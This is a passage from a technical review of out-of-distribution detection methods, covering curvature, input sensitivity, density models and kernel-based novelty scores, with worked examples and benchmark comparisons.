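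That term does not affect the trace in a ReLU network with fixed normalisation statistics, as at test time. If all the other weights stay fixed, each logit is piecewise linear in any single weight, so its second derivative with respect to that weight is zero wherever it exists. The extra term therefore has a zero diagonal, and the trace of the Hessian equals the trace of the Fisher information for either loss and any label. The largest eigenvalue can still depend on the choice of loss.

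The earlier formula for the Fisher trace, an average of squared gradient norms, takes only a few steps to derive. Let g_k = ∇_w log p_k, and let e_k be the list with 1 for class k and 0 elsewhere. The chain rule gives g_k = J_wᵀ(e_k − p). Averaging (e_k − p)(e_k − p)ᵀ over the predicted probabilities gives diag(p) − ppᵀ, so

F(x) = J_wᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J_w = Σ_k p_k g_k g_kᵀ

The diagonal of g_k g_kᵀ holds the squared entries of g_k, so tr F(x) = Σ_k p_k ‖g_k‖².

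For the weights of the last layer, the gradient is (e_k − p)hᵀ. Its squared norm is ‖h‖² (1 − 2p_k + Σ_j p_j²), where ‖h‖ is the Euclidean length of the feature vector. Averaging over k gives

tr F_last(x) = ‖h‖² (1 − Σ_k p_k²)

The second factor measures the prediction's uncertainty. It is zero for a certain prediction and largest for a uniform one. If familiar inputs have longer feature vectors and more confident predictions than unfamiliar ones, the first factor raises their trace and the second lowers it. For the prediction (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) the uncertainty factor is 0.185, and for (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) it is 0.62. If both inputs have feature vectors of length 10, the traces are 18.5 and 62. If the second input's feature vector has length 5 instead, its trace falls to 15.5, and the first input has the higher curvature.

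This trace is the squared variant of ExGrad that Igoe and colleagues tested. On their small data sets, its last-layer version had an average AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.933 for the uncertainty factor alone and 0.932 for the model's confidence. The uncertainty factor and confidence also scored almost the same on ImageNet, at 0.799 and 0.792. In these tests, then, the uncertainty factor was little more than another measure of confidence.

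Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, also found larger Fisher traces for OOD inputs and attributed this to the same two factors. Because multiplying the two has limitations, they used scores that add them instead.

### FOLD measures curvature in the features

FOLD leaves the weights alone and measures how the energy curves when the feature vector changes. The last layer is linear in h, so the chain rule leaves a single term. The feature Hessian is

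∇²_h L = Wᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W

Let w_k be the row of W that belongs to class k. The trace is then

Σ_k p_k ‖w_k‖² − ‖Σ_k p_k w_k‖² = ½ Σ_j Σ_k p_j p_k ‖w_j − w_k‖²

The length of h affects this trace only through the probabilities. If the class weights are orthogonal and all have squared norm s, the squared distance between any two of them is 2s, and the trace becomes s(1 − Σ_k p_k²), which varies across inputs only with the model's confidence. With s = 4, it is 0.74 for the prediction (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and 2.48 for (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The trace is proportional to 1 − Σ_k p_k² whenever all the class weights are equally far apart, even if they aren't orthogonal.

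When the distances between class weights differ, the feature Hessian also depends on which classes the model confuses. Suppose a prediction is split evenly between two classes whose weights again have squared norm 4. If the weights are orthogonal, their squared distance is 8 and the trace is 2. If they have a cosine similarity of 0.75, as might happen with two breeds of dog, the squared distance is 2 and the trace is 0.5. Under FOLD, uncertainty between similar classes is therefore a weaker sign of an unfamiliar input.

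Park and colleagues tested whether this extra information helps by comparing the feature Hessian with the logit Hessian, diag(p) − ppᵀ, whose trace is 1 − Σ_k p_k². Both had an AUROC of 0.925 on CIFAR-10. The feature Hessian did better on the other three benchmarks, with 0.819 against 0.813 on CIFAR-100, 0.887 against 0.864 on ImageNet-200 and 0.857 against 0.841 on ImageNet-1K. Knowing how far apart the classes lie may help when there are many of them, although other confidence measures also beat the logit Hessian on ImageNet-200.

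### Rescaling the features changes the temperature

To stop long feature vectors from flattening the curvature, FOLD divides h by ‖h‖^α, with α between 0 and 1, before computing the probabilities. If we ignore the bias, this divides every logit by ‖h‖^α, so it acts as a softmax temperature that varies by input.

In the earlier example of one feature direction at lengths 5 and 10, the confidences were 0.69 and 0.91. With α = 0.2, they fall to 0.60 and 0.77. With α = 1, both inputs have logits of (0.3, 0, 0) and a confidence of 0.40, so feature length no longer has any effect.

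Park and colleagues applied the same rescaling to the model's confidence, which allows a direct comparison with FOLD:

| AUROC | Confidence | FOLD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no rescaling | 0.898 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-10, full rescaling (α = 1) | 0.920 | 0.925 |
| ImageNet-200, no rescaling | 0.874 | 0.878 |
| ImageNet-200, partial rescaling | 0.883 | 0.887 |
| ImageNet-200, full rescaling (α = 1) | 0.877 | 0.622 |

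Without rescaling, FOLD performs almost exactly as well as confidence. With the best rescaling for each score, its advantage is 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and 0.003 on ImageNet-200. On CIFAR-10, most of FOLD's improvement over ordinary confidence comes from temperature rescaling, which works nearly as well without any second derivatives.

FOLD fails on ImageNet-200 when the features are fully rescaled. Park and colleagues attribute this to the loss of useful information about feature size, but that can't be the whole explanation, because confidence computed from the same rescaled features still reached 0.877. The scores probably also respond differently to small logits. When all the logits are small, each of the 200 probabilities is close to 1/200, but the largest still reflects how far the top logit stands above the average. FOLD's trace then depends mainly on which classes have weights far from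 the average class weight, and that may have little to do with whether the input is familiar. The energy score, which approaches the average logit plus a constant, also fell, from 0.875 to 0.649. The ten class weights of the CIFAR-10 network are presumably spaced more evenly.

The exponent α therefore has to be chosen carefully. The standard version of FOLD chooses it using a separate set of OOD images, which gives values near 1 for CIFAR-10 and near 0.2 for ImageNet. An automatic version, AutoFOLD, uses only labelled ID images. It makes an artificial OOD example from each one by setting the logit of the correct class to minus infinity, which removes that class from the prediction. If the logits are (3, 0, 0) and the first class is correct, the masked prediction is split 50–50 between the other two classes. AutoFOLD tries 100 values of α and keeps the one that best separates the original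 predictions from the masked ones, as measured by the AUROC averaged over the classes.

Masking a logit leaves the feature vector unchanged, so each artificial example has the same feature length as the image it came from. The procedure therefore can't show whether real OOD images have longer or shorter features, although α controls how much feature length matters. AutoFOLD's AUROC matched FOLD's on CIFAR-10 and was within 0.003 of it on ImageNet-200, but was lower on CIFAR-100 (0.798 versus 0.819) and ImageNet-1K (0.844 versus 0.857). When the CIFAR-100 network was tested on CIFAR-10 images, AutoFOLD reached only 0.710, compared with 0.785 for ordinary confidence.

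### How much of the signal is confidence?

We can't tell from FOLD's close match with confidence what drives the curvature of the full network, because that curvature also depends on the parameter Jacobian, which could be larger for unfamiliar inputs. *Implicit Jacobian regularization weighted with impurity of probability output* (2023) gives some reason to expect this. It reports that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to keep this Jacobian small, most strongly where the predicted probabilities are mixed. If this effect were confined to inputs like the training data, the Jacobian would be larger for other inputs.

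Park and colleagues report averages that allow a rough check of whether larger Jacobians contribute much to the difference between ID and OOD images. If they do, the trace over all the weights should rise more from ID to OOD images than the trace of the feature Hessian, which depends only on the probabilities and the fixed class weights.

| OOD trace divided by ID trace | All weights | Feature Hessian |
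|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet-1K, far-OOD | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The ratios are nearly the same, so lower confidence on OOD images can account for most of the average difference in curvature, leaving little to attribute to the Jacobian. But these are ratios of averages, so the Jacobian could still help separate individual images that have the same confidence.

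In *Detecting unusual input to neural networks*, Martin and Elster (2020) found evidence that unfamiliar inputs sometimes do sit where the loss curves more sharply. They measured the Fisher information along one direction in weight space, the one that would most quickly make the current prediction more certain. Their network classified photographs into six types of scene, and they made unusual inputs by inverting the green colour channel, which cut its accuracy from about 80% to 30%. This curvature measure detected the altered images with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.63 for a standard uncertainty measure, the entropy of the predicted probabilities. Averaging the entropy over five separately trained networks also gave 0.76, but takes much more computation. The test used one small network and altered colours rather than new classes, but the gain over entropy is far larger than FOLD's gain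 over confidence.

Other detectors compare the curvature at an input with the curvature over the training data. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) scores an input by the trace of the product of F(x) and a matrix that gives most weight to directions in which the training loss is flat. Two inputs with the same Fisher trace can therefore receive different scores.

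The training curvature doesn't always improve detection, though. The Laplace approximation treats the trained weights as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution that is narrow in directions where the training loss curves sharply. An input is uncertain if its output varies a lot across this distribution. In *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov (2023) applied the method to the last layer and replaced the curvature matrix with the same constant λ in every direction. This version matched or beat three curvature-based versions in five of six comparisons. The curvature matrix was therefore unnecessary there, but the margins over the best of the three were at most about 0.006, too small to show that it did harm.

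With the constant in place, each logit has variance ‖h‖²/λ, which again depends on feature length. A common approximation for averaging the softmax over this variance divides the logits by √(1 + π‖h‖²/(8λ)). This divisor is another temperature that rises with feature length, much like FOLD's.

If most of the signal comes from confidence, curvature should fail on unfamiliar inputs that the model classifies confidently. Park and colleagues' theorem supporting FOLD does not cover this case. It concerns two classes whose features form bell-shaped clouds on either side of a decision boundary. In this setting, curvature is proportional to p(1 − p). They prove that the expected curvature is higher for OOD inputs if the centres of the OOD clouds are no farther from the boundary than those of the ID clouds. If the OOD clouds are farther away, the same argument gives the opposite result, because p(1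 − p) shrinks with distance from the boundary, from 0.045 at a logit difference of 3 to 0.0025 at a difference of 6.

Martin and Elster saw this failure when they added more and more random noise to a photograph of a street. At moderate noise, where the network began to misclassify the image, their Fisher measure rose well above the other uncertainty scores. With stronger noise, the network gave a wrong class a probability of almost 1, and the Fisher measure and the other scores fell towards zero.

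## Is the network more sensitive to its input far from the training data?

The input Jacobian describes how a prediction responds to changes in the input, such as a slight brightening of a few pixels, whereas the measures in the last section describe how it responds to changes in the weights. Training rewards a network for giving the same answer to many slightly different pictures of one object, so its output should change little near familiar images. Sensitivity rises in the gaps between training examples, but it can fall almost to zero far from all of them.

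### Estimating the size of the Jacobian

The squared Frobenius norm of the input Jacobian is the sum of the squared derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel. One backward pass through the network gives one row of the matrix, so an exact value takes ten passes for ten classes and 1,000 for ImageNet. For Jacobians between hidden layers, which have hundreds of rows, random projections are cheaper. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, draw two random vectors v and w, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and compute the single number wᵀJv. Its expected square is

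E[(wᵀJv)²] = Σ_{i,k} Σ_{j,l} E[w_i w_k] E[v_j v_l] J_ij J_kl = Σ_{i,j} J_ij²

When (wᵀJv)² is averaged over random w and v, the terms that multiply two different entries of J average to zero, as in Hutchinson's method, so only the squared entries remain. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), the squared norm is 6. If the random entries are +1 or −1, (wᵀJv)² is 16 in a quarter of cases, 4 in half and 0 in the rest, which averages to 6. A single draw can be far off, so Jelenić and colleagues average 50 draws. Using ‖Jv‖² instead gives the same average with less variation. In this example, it is 10 or 2 with equal probability.

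### Blends of training images

Novak and colleagues measured how sensitivity changes with distance from the training data by following loops through the space of MNIST images. One loop passed through three training digits of different classes, another through three digits of the same class, and a third through random locations. Between the digits, the points on the first two loops are blends, such as a 3 faded over a 7. They averaged the results over 128 networks, each with 20 layers.

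The Jacobian norm dropped sharply near each training digit and rose in between, more so between digits of different classes than between digits of the same class. It stayed roughly constant along the random loop. The number of linear pieces that the path crossed followed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that training makes the network less sensitive near the training points, but weaker evidence that sensitivity can detect unfamiliar images. The network has to change its answer somewhere between a 3 and a 7, so its output must be sensitive there. But a photograph of a lorry is not a blend of two animals, so an animal classifier need not change its answer near it. A detector must also distinguish unfamiliar images from new images of familiar kinds, which also lie some distance from any training image.

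### Sensitivity of the probabilities is mostly confidence

Novak and colleagues differentiated the predicted probabilities rather than the logits, which multiplies the logit Jacobian by diag(p) − ppᵀ. They show how much of the result this matrix explains. Suppose that the gradients of the logits have about the same length for all classes and inputs, and point in unrelated directions. If one class has probability q and the other n − 1 classes share the rest equally, the norm is approximately

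√M (1 − q) √(n²q² + n − 2) / (n − 1)

where M is the average squared length of a logit's gradient. With ten classes, this gives 0.32√M for a confidence of 0.5, 0.10√M for 0.9 and 0.011√M for 0.99. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the measured norms followed the predicted relationship with the loss closely. The formula gives the same value whether or not the favoured class is correct, which explains why some misclassified images had tiny Jacobian norms.

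The logit Jacobian doesn't contain this confidence factor, but Novak and colleagues found that it predicted test performance less well. Much of the probability Jacobian's usefulness therefore probably came from confidence.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) takes the same approach further in a measure for language models. It treats the output weights as random and derives an approximate Jacobian norm that depends on the input only through the second and third moments of the predicted probabilities, Σ_i p_i² and Σ_i p_i³. The norm therefore takes little computation, but a detector that used this approximation would have no information beyond the probabilities.

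### Sensitivity between layers

The detector of Jelenić and colleagues, called BLOOD, avoids the softmax by measuring the Jacobian from one layer to the next. They expected a trained network to transform familiar text smoothly from layer to layer and unfamiliar text less smoothly, so a large norm counts as evidence that an input is OOD. They tested two language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, after training them on eight text classification tasks. The OOD inputs were sentences from a large and varied general corpus. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight tasks, using BLOOD's last-layer version:

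| Detector | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.785 | 0.803 |
| Energy score | 0.834 | 0.820 |
| BLOOD, last layer | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.925 | 0.900 |

BLOOD did better than confidence on 12 of the 16 combinations of model and task. The Mahalanobis distance beat BLOOD on 15, but it requires the training data, while BLOOD can be computed from the network's weights alone.

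Two further tests suggest that BLOOD responds to something other than confidence. In the first, the models were trained on film reviews, and the OOD inputs were Yelp reviews. Yelp reviews are longer and state their opinions more clearly, so the models were often more confident about them than about the film reviews. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.543 with RoBERTa and 0.430 with ELECTRA, while BLOOD reached 0.627 and 0.594. In the second test, the models were trained on half the topics in a collection of newsgroup posts, and the OOD inputs were posts on the other half. BLOOD did worse than confidence on this test, at 0.616 against 0.695 with RoBERTa. Sensitivity between layers seems to be better for detecting a change in the style or source of a text than for detecting a new topic.

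The signal also depends on the difficulty of the training task. When Jelenić and colleagues reduced a set of patents to only two classes, BLOOD's AUROC with ELECTRA fell from 0.967 to 0.717, while that of confidence rose from 0.786 to 0.932. To find out why, they compared each model's internal representations before and after training. On easier tasks, training mostly smoothed the transformations of familiar text and left those of unfamiliar text unchanged. On harder tasks, training changed RoBERTa more and also sharpened its transformations of unfamiliar text. BLOOD's signal is thus partly a side effect of how much the network had to change to fit its training data.

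### Counting the linear pieces around an input

The density of region boundaries near an input shows how soon its Jacobian stops describing a ReLU network's behaviour. Patel and Montúfar, who add noise to the biases to obtain a smooth density, give a formula for calculating it. At an input x it is approximately

Σ_i E[ ‖∇z_i(x)‖ ρ_i(z_i(x)) ]

The sum runs over the neurons that can affect the output at x. Here z_i is the input to neuron i before its bias is added, and ρ_i is the probability density of its noisy bias. The bias sets the level at which the neuron switches on. A neuron adds a lot to the sum if it is close to switching and its input changes quickly with x.

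The evidence is mixed on whether this density differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Novak and colleagues found that training points lay where boundaries were sparse. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST and measured the distance to the nearest boundary from 10,000 points of random noise with the same mean and variance as the digits at each pixel. In a network with N neurons, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. Real training and test digits gave similar results, so average boundary distance would hardly have distinguished digits from noise in these networks.

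The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. Patel and Montúfar reproduce evidence that the number of regions near the data drops late in training, when the network already fits its training examples. Novak and colleagues' networks fitted every training image, while Hanin and Rolnick's trained for up to 20 passes through the data and reached 95–98% accuracy on test images. If the drop comes late, a detector based on region density could fail on a network whose training was stopped early, even if that network classified well.

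*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) tested region counts directly as an OOD score, with ImageNet as the in-distribution data. It counted boundaries around versions of each image with different amounts of noise. The AUROC was 0.990 for MNIST digits and 0.858 for butterflies, but 0.507 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.587 for ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of classes absent from ImageNet. The average over eight OOD sets was 0.667, below the 0.710 reached by a comparison of simple texture statistics within the same framework. Region counts also added little to a combination of several measures. Leaving them out of a classifier trained to recognise the type of shift lowered its accuracy only from 62.0% to 61.7%.

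### Far enough away, the network is linear

There is also a mathematical reason not to expect high complexity at every unfamiliar input. Start at any point a and move in a fixed direction v, so that the input is a + tv for growing t. Along this line, the network is a function of the single number t. Hanin and Rolnick note that a ReLU network with one input has at most 2^N linear pieces, where N is its number of neurons. Since this number is finite, there must be a last piece that continues forever. On it, the logit of each class k has the form

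z_k = α_k + β_k t

If one class has a larger slope β_k than all the others, its lead grows without limit and its probability approaches 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf used this argument in 2019 to show that ReLU networks can assign a probability close to 1 to a class for inputs arbitrarily far from their training data. The same path eventually crosses no more boundaries, the logit Jacobian stops changing, and the sensitivity of the probabilities falls towards zero.

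A network with one input and two hidden units shows all of this. Suppose it has to separate class A, with training inputs between −1.2 and −0.4, from class B, with training inputs between 0.4 and 1.2. Let the logit of B minus the logit of A be

d(x) = 1.5 ReLU(x + 1) − 1.5 ReLU(1 − x)

Between −1 and 1 this is the line 3x. Beyond the joins at −1 and 1, it continues forever with a slope of 1.5.

| Input | Confidence | Slope of d | Slope of probability | Distance to nearest join |
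|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, familiar | 0.917 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.2 |
| 0, between the classes | 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5, far away | 0.9999 | 1.5 | 0.0002 | 4 |
| 10, farther away | over 0.999999 | 1.5 | 0.0000001 | 9 |

A detector that rejects inputs with a high probability slope would reject 0 but accept 5 and 10 more readily than it accepts the familiar input. The reverse rule would reject 5 and 10 but accept 0. The slope of d can't separate 0 from 0.8. If the biases have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the density of joins is 0.74 at 0.8, 0.22 at 0 and about 10⁻¹⁴ at 5. In this network, unlike those of Novak and colleagues, boundaries are densest near the training data.

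The argument is weaker for ordinary images, because pixel values are bounded and no photograph can lie arbitrarily far along a line. The last linear piece might begin only outside the range of valid images. The argument applies more directly to inputs without fixed limits, such as sensor readings, where a broken instrument can report a value a thousand times larger than any in the training data.

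### Checking which region an input is in

Another approach records which regions the training data occupy instead of counting how many regions lie nearby. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that first groups the training examples of each class by activation pattern, meaning which neurons are on and which are off. For image networks, it groups them by the fraction of positions at which each filter is active. The detector then stores the smallest and largest values that a set of internal variables take in each group. A new input's score is the number of variables that fall outside these ranges for the best-fitting group in the predicted class.

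This method rejects both kinds of unfamiliar input when applied to the two hidden units of the small network above. For class B, the input to the first unit, x + 1, ranges from 1.4 to 2.2 in training, and the input to the second, 1 − x, ranges from −0.2 to 0.6. At x = 5 the inputs are 6 and −4, both outside these ranges. At x = 0 both are 1, which is outside the ranges for either class. At x = 0.8 they are 1.8 and 0.2, both within the class B ranges.

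The detector succeeds here because it uses a record of where the training data were. Yahiaoui and colleagues describe it as distance-based, so good performance would not show that the network's function is more complex around unfamiliar inputs. The number of variables out of range measures how unusual the network's internal state is, and that state can be unusual even where the function is flat.

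### Why density models prefer house numbers

The input Jacobian also appears in models that estimate how probable an image is. A normalizing flow, such as Glow, learns an invertible function g that turns an image x into a list u = g(x) of the same length, whose density q is simple, usually a bell curve. The density of the image then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log q(g(x)) + log |det ∂g/∂x|

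The last part, the volume term, measures how much g stretches the space around x. If g(x) = 2x in one dimension, an interval of length 1 becomes one of length 2, so it covers twice as much probability under q and the density at x doubles. The volume term is the sum of the logarithms of the Jacobian's singular values, while the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of their squares. So in a flow, greater sensitivity to the input raises the density and makes an image look more familiar.

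A model can assign a higher density to images of house numbers than to photographs like those it was trained on, the problem that Serrà and colleagues set out to correct. Nalisnick and colleagues drew attention to it in 2019 with a model trained on CIFAR-10. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) reports that this model needed an average of 3.46 bits per colour value for CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for SVHN's house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher density. Each image has 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels with three values each), so the gap of 1.07 bits per value adds up to about 3,290 bits per image. Dauncey and colleagues found the same reversal in Glow and in a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise.

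The volume term shows how this can happen. A flow might predict each colour value from its neighbours, with mean m and spread s, and output u = (x − m)/s. The derivative is 1/s, so each value adds −log s to the volume term. On a plain wall, the neighbours predict a pixel almost exactly, so s is small and the volume term is large. Halving s adds one bit to the log-density, so a model would produce a gap of 1.07 bits if it predicted the values in house numbers about twice as precisely as those in CIFAR-10 photographs. It can learn to do this from sky and other plain areas in its training images.

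A model can assign high density to a region and still give it very little probability, because a region's probability is its average density times its volume, and volumes vary enormously in thousands of dimensions. Dauncey and colleagues calculate that all of MNIST fits inside a set of smooth images with a volume of about 10⁻¹¹⁶, where the cube of all possible images has volume 1. A model that gave this set a total probability of one in a million would still have an average density of about 10¹¹⁰ there.

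The reversal can happen even when the volume term is constant. Suppose a model has correctly learned that each of D values follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The all-zero image, which is uniform grey, then has the highest density. Yet the model would almost never generate anything near that image, because real samples have a squared length close to D.

The volume term also depends on how the image is represented as numbers. Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness. The log-densities shifted by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per value, even though the pictures stayed the same. The difference between the largest and smallest shifts exceeds the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so changing the colour format could reverse the ranking of two images.

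### Correcting for compressed size

Serrà and colleagues' correction subtracts the image's compressed size from its negative log-density. A file compressor, like a flow, exploits the fact that neighbouring pixels can be predicted from one another. The difference measures how well the trained model predicts the image compared with a method that doesn't use the training set. A plain wall is easy for both to predict, so its simplicity no longer makes it look like training data.

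This correction takes little compute, but Dauncey and colleagues point out that it needs a compressor suited to the data. PNG is a reasonable choice for photographs, but a table of patient records has no obvious equivalent.

### Density and local intrinsic dimension

Another remedy is to estimate the missing volume using the model's local intrinsic dimension at x, which is the number of independent directions in which we can move away from x while staying where the model places its probability. For example, a uniform grey square might vary only in brightness and hue, while a photograph of a forest can vary in thousands of ways.

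Suppose the data have ten dimensions, and each region where the model places its probability has width 1 along its own directions and thickness 0.1 in the others. The familiar data occupy an 8-dimensional region with volume 0.1² = 0.01. This region holds nearly all the probability, so its density is about 100. Another region is 3-dimensional and has volume 0.1⁷. If it holds only one ten-thousandth of the probability, its density is 1,000, ten times that of the familiar data, even though the model would generate an input from it only about once in 10,000 attempts. Such a region can be identified by its combination of low dimension and high density.

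Kamkari and colleagues proposed a detector along these lines in 2024. It accepts an input only if both its density and its local intrinsic dimension are high enough. In a flow, we can estimate the dimension from the Jacobian of the inverse function, which maps u back to x. This function stretches a small ball around u into an ellipsoid around x, and we count the axes that aren't negligibly short. The estimate depends on how short an axis must be before we ignore it.

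Patel and Montúfar study a related quantity in classifiers, the average rank of the Jacobian from the input to a hidden layer. They prove a connection between this rank and region density. Networks with low-dimensional features tend to have fewer region boundaries near the data. Low dimension is a possible warning sign, but well-trained networks also show it on familiar data, so a detector has to compare it with the values that are normal for that model. A training photograph of a clear sky could also have high region density and low dimension, which would cause a false alarm.

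### Gradient norms, layer by layer

Dauncey and colleagues use the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the model's weights, g = ∇_w log p(x). Like Lee and AlRegib, they expect it to be larger for unfamiliar inputs. Changing the colour format adds a term to log p(x) that depends on the image but not on the weights. The term's derivative with respect to the weights is zero, so the gradient is the same in either format.

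The classical way to measure the size of this gradient is the score statistic, gᵀF⁻¹g, where F is the Fisher information averaged over images that the model generates. Multiplying by F⁻¹ puts weights with typically large and typically small gradients on the same scale. For their 44-million-weight Glow model, F would take up about 7,700 terabytes. In the small blocks of F that they could compute, diagonal entries were about five times larger than the others. They therefore replace F within each layer with a single constant, which reduces that layer's statistic to its squared gradient norm.

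The method treats each layer's gradient norm separately because typical norms differ by orders of magnitude between layers, and a few layers would dominate a total. For each layer, it fits a bell curve to the logarithm of the norm on held-out familiar images. A new image's score is the sum of its layers' negative log-densities under these curves. An unusually small gradient also raises the score, so the method doesn't rely on the expectation that anomalous images produce large gradients.

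Their comparison is with the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues, which rejects an image if its log-density is either much higher or much lower than the training average. They trained a model on each of five image data sets and tested it on the other four, giving 20 pairs. These are the AUROCs for single images:

| | Glow | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.860 | 0.901 |
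| Gradient norms, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.875 | 0.557 |
| Typicality, average of 20 pairs | 0.726 | 0.704 |
| Gradient norms, average of 20 pairs | 0.852 | 0.726 |

Gradient norms have a clear advantage on Glow but almost none on the diffusion model. Dauncey and colleagues suggest the number of layers matters, since Glow has 1,353 and the diffusion model has 276. On the pair that made the problem famous, both methods did worse than the AUROC of 0.950 that Serrà and colleagues achieved using compressed file size, though the Glow models were not identical. Gradient norms also failed on some apparently easy pairs. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for photographs of celebrities' faces was 0.516. It rose to 0.953 when each test used five images from the same source, but a detector that has to judge inputs one at a time can't pool them.

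The grey image from the bell-curve example shows why density and gradients can complement each other. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) analyses that model with its mean as the only trainable quantity. The gradient for one image is then x itself, and the score statistic is ‖x‖². This is zero for the grey image, so a test that rejects only large gradients would not flag it. The typicality test rejects it because its density is far too high. Five copies of one ordinary image pass the typicality test because each has a typical density, but their gradients all point in the same direction, so the score statistic is five times larger than for five independent images.

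Bergamin and colleagues convert each statistic into a p-value, the share of familiar images with a value at least as extreme, and add the logarithms of the two p-values. They found this combination more accurate overall than either test alone. Jaziri and colleagues build on an earlier proof to give a general reason for combining scores. Unless a score identifies each input almost uniquely, some other distributions of inputs produce exactly the same distribution of scores, so no threshold on that score can detect them.

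Combining measurements of input sensitivity can also help. Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a network to estimate the gradient of the log-density with respect to the image at several levels of added noise. They recorded the gradient's length at each level and fitted a second model to the lists of lengths from familiar images. The method separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN effectively, without assuming whether unfamiliar images have longer or shorter gradients. Unlike the gradients of Dauncey and colleagues, these are taken with respect to the image, so they still depend on the colour format.

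## Can a kernel measure how far an input lies from what the network learned?

Gradient norms, curvature and input sensitivity mostly describe the network at one input, and they depend on the training data only through the trained weights. A kernel explicitly compares a new input with each training example by measuring their similarity.

### Novelty and contradiction

Kernel regression predicts g(x) = kᵀK⁻¹y, where K holds the similarities between training inputs, k holds those between x and the training inputs, and y holds the training targets. The uncovered part of x is r(x) = K(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k, which statisticians call the posterior variance. If we model the unknown function as a Gaussian process with covariance K(x, x′) between its values at x and x′, r(x) is the variance that remains at x after we fix the function's values at the training inputs. It is zero at a training input and close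 to K(x, x) at an input unlike any of them.

The same quantity appeared earlier in the formula for how much the squared norm of g grows when g must also pass through a new point x with target t. To see why, let u(x′) be the covariance that remains between the values at x′ and x after we fix the training values. This function is zero at every training input and equals r(x) at x. Adding a multiple c·u to g therefore preserves the fit to the training data, and reaching the new target takes c = (t − g(x)) / r(x). In the kernel's function space, any function that is zero at all the training inputs is perpendicular to g, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared norms add. The squared norm of u is r(x), so the increase is

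c² r(x) = (t − g(x))² / r(x)

Suppose the only training point is x = 0, with y = 1, and the kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two inputs. Then g(x) = exp(−x²/2) and r(x) = 1 − exp(−x²).

| New input | Prediction g(x) | Variance r(x) | Added norm, label 1 | Added norm, label −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.0025 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.632 | 0.24 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.9999 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

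At 0.1, the label −1 gives a very large added norm because the function has to drop from 1 to −1 over a tenth of a unit. At 3, the added norm is about 1 for either label because the training point has almost no influence there. Variance detects inputs unlike the training data, while added norm detects labels that contradict it, so a mislabelled copy of a training image would have a huge added norm and almost no variance.

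A detector can't measure contradiction directly without a label. Using the prediction g(x) in place of the label gives an added norm of zero everywhere. Using the closer of the two labels gives an added norm of 0.0025 at 0.1 and 0.98 at 3, so in this example the added norm again tracks novelty.

### The part of a gradient that training did not cover

With the tangent kernel of a one-output network, each training example contributes one gradient with respect to the weights. The term kᵀK⁻¹k is the squared length of the new input's gradient projected onto the span of these training gradients, and r(x) is the squared length of the remainder. A small weight change along the remainder changes the output at x but, to first order, leaves the training outputs unchanged.

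Suppose a model has three weights and the training gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). An input with gradient (2, 1, 0.5) has a squared gradient norm of 5.25, of which 0.25 lies outside the span of the training gradients. An input with gradient (0, 0, 0.8) has a squared norm of 0.64, all of it outside the span. The gradient norm is higher for the first input, but the kernel measure r(x) is higher for the second because it also depends on the gradient's direction.

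Two problems arise in a real network. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with ten outputs each, give a kernel matrix of 500,000 rows and columns, which takes about a terabyte to store. There may also be nothing left over. If the training set supplies more gradients than the network has weights, they can span every direction, and r(x) is then zero for all inputs. Practical methods therefore remove only the directions that matter most to the training predictions. (The loss kernel avoids gradients altogether, and compares how the losses at two inputs respond to small random changes in the weights.)

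SCOD, the detector described in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, does this with the Fisher information. It averages F(x) over the training data and finds the eigenvectors of the average. The eigenvalue λ_j of each one measures how strongly a weight change in that direction affects the training predictions. SCOD's score starts from the Fisher trace of the new input and reduces the contribution of each direction to a share

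1 / (1 + 2Mε²λ_j)

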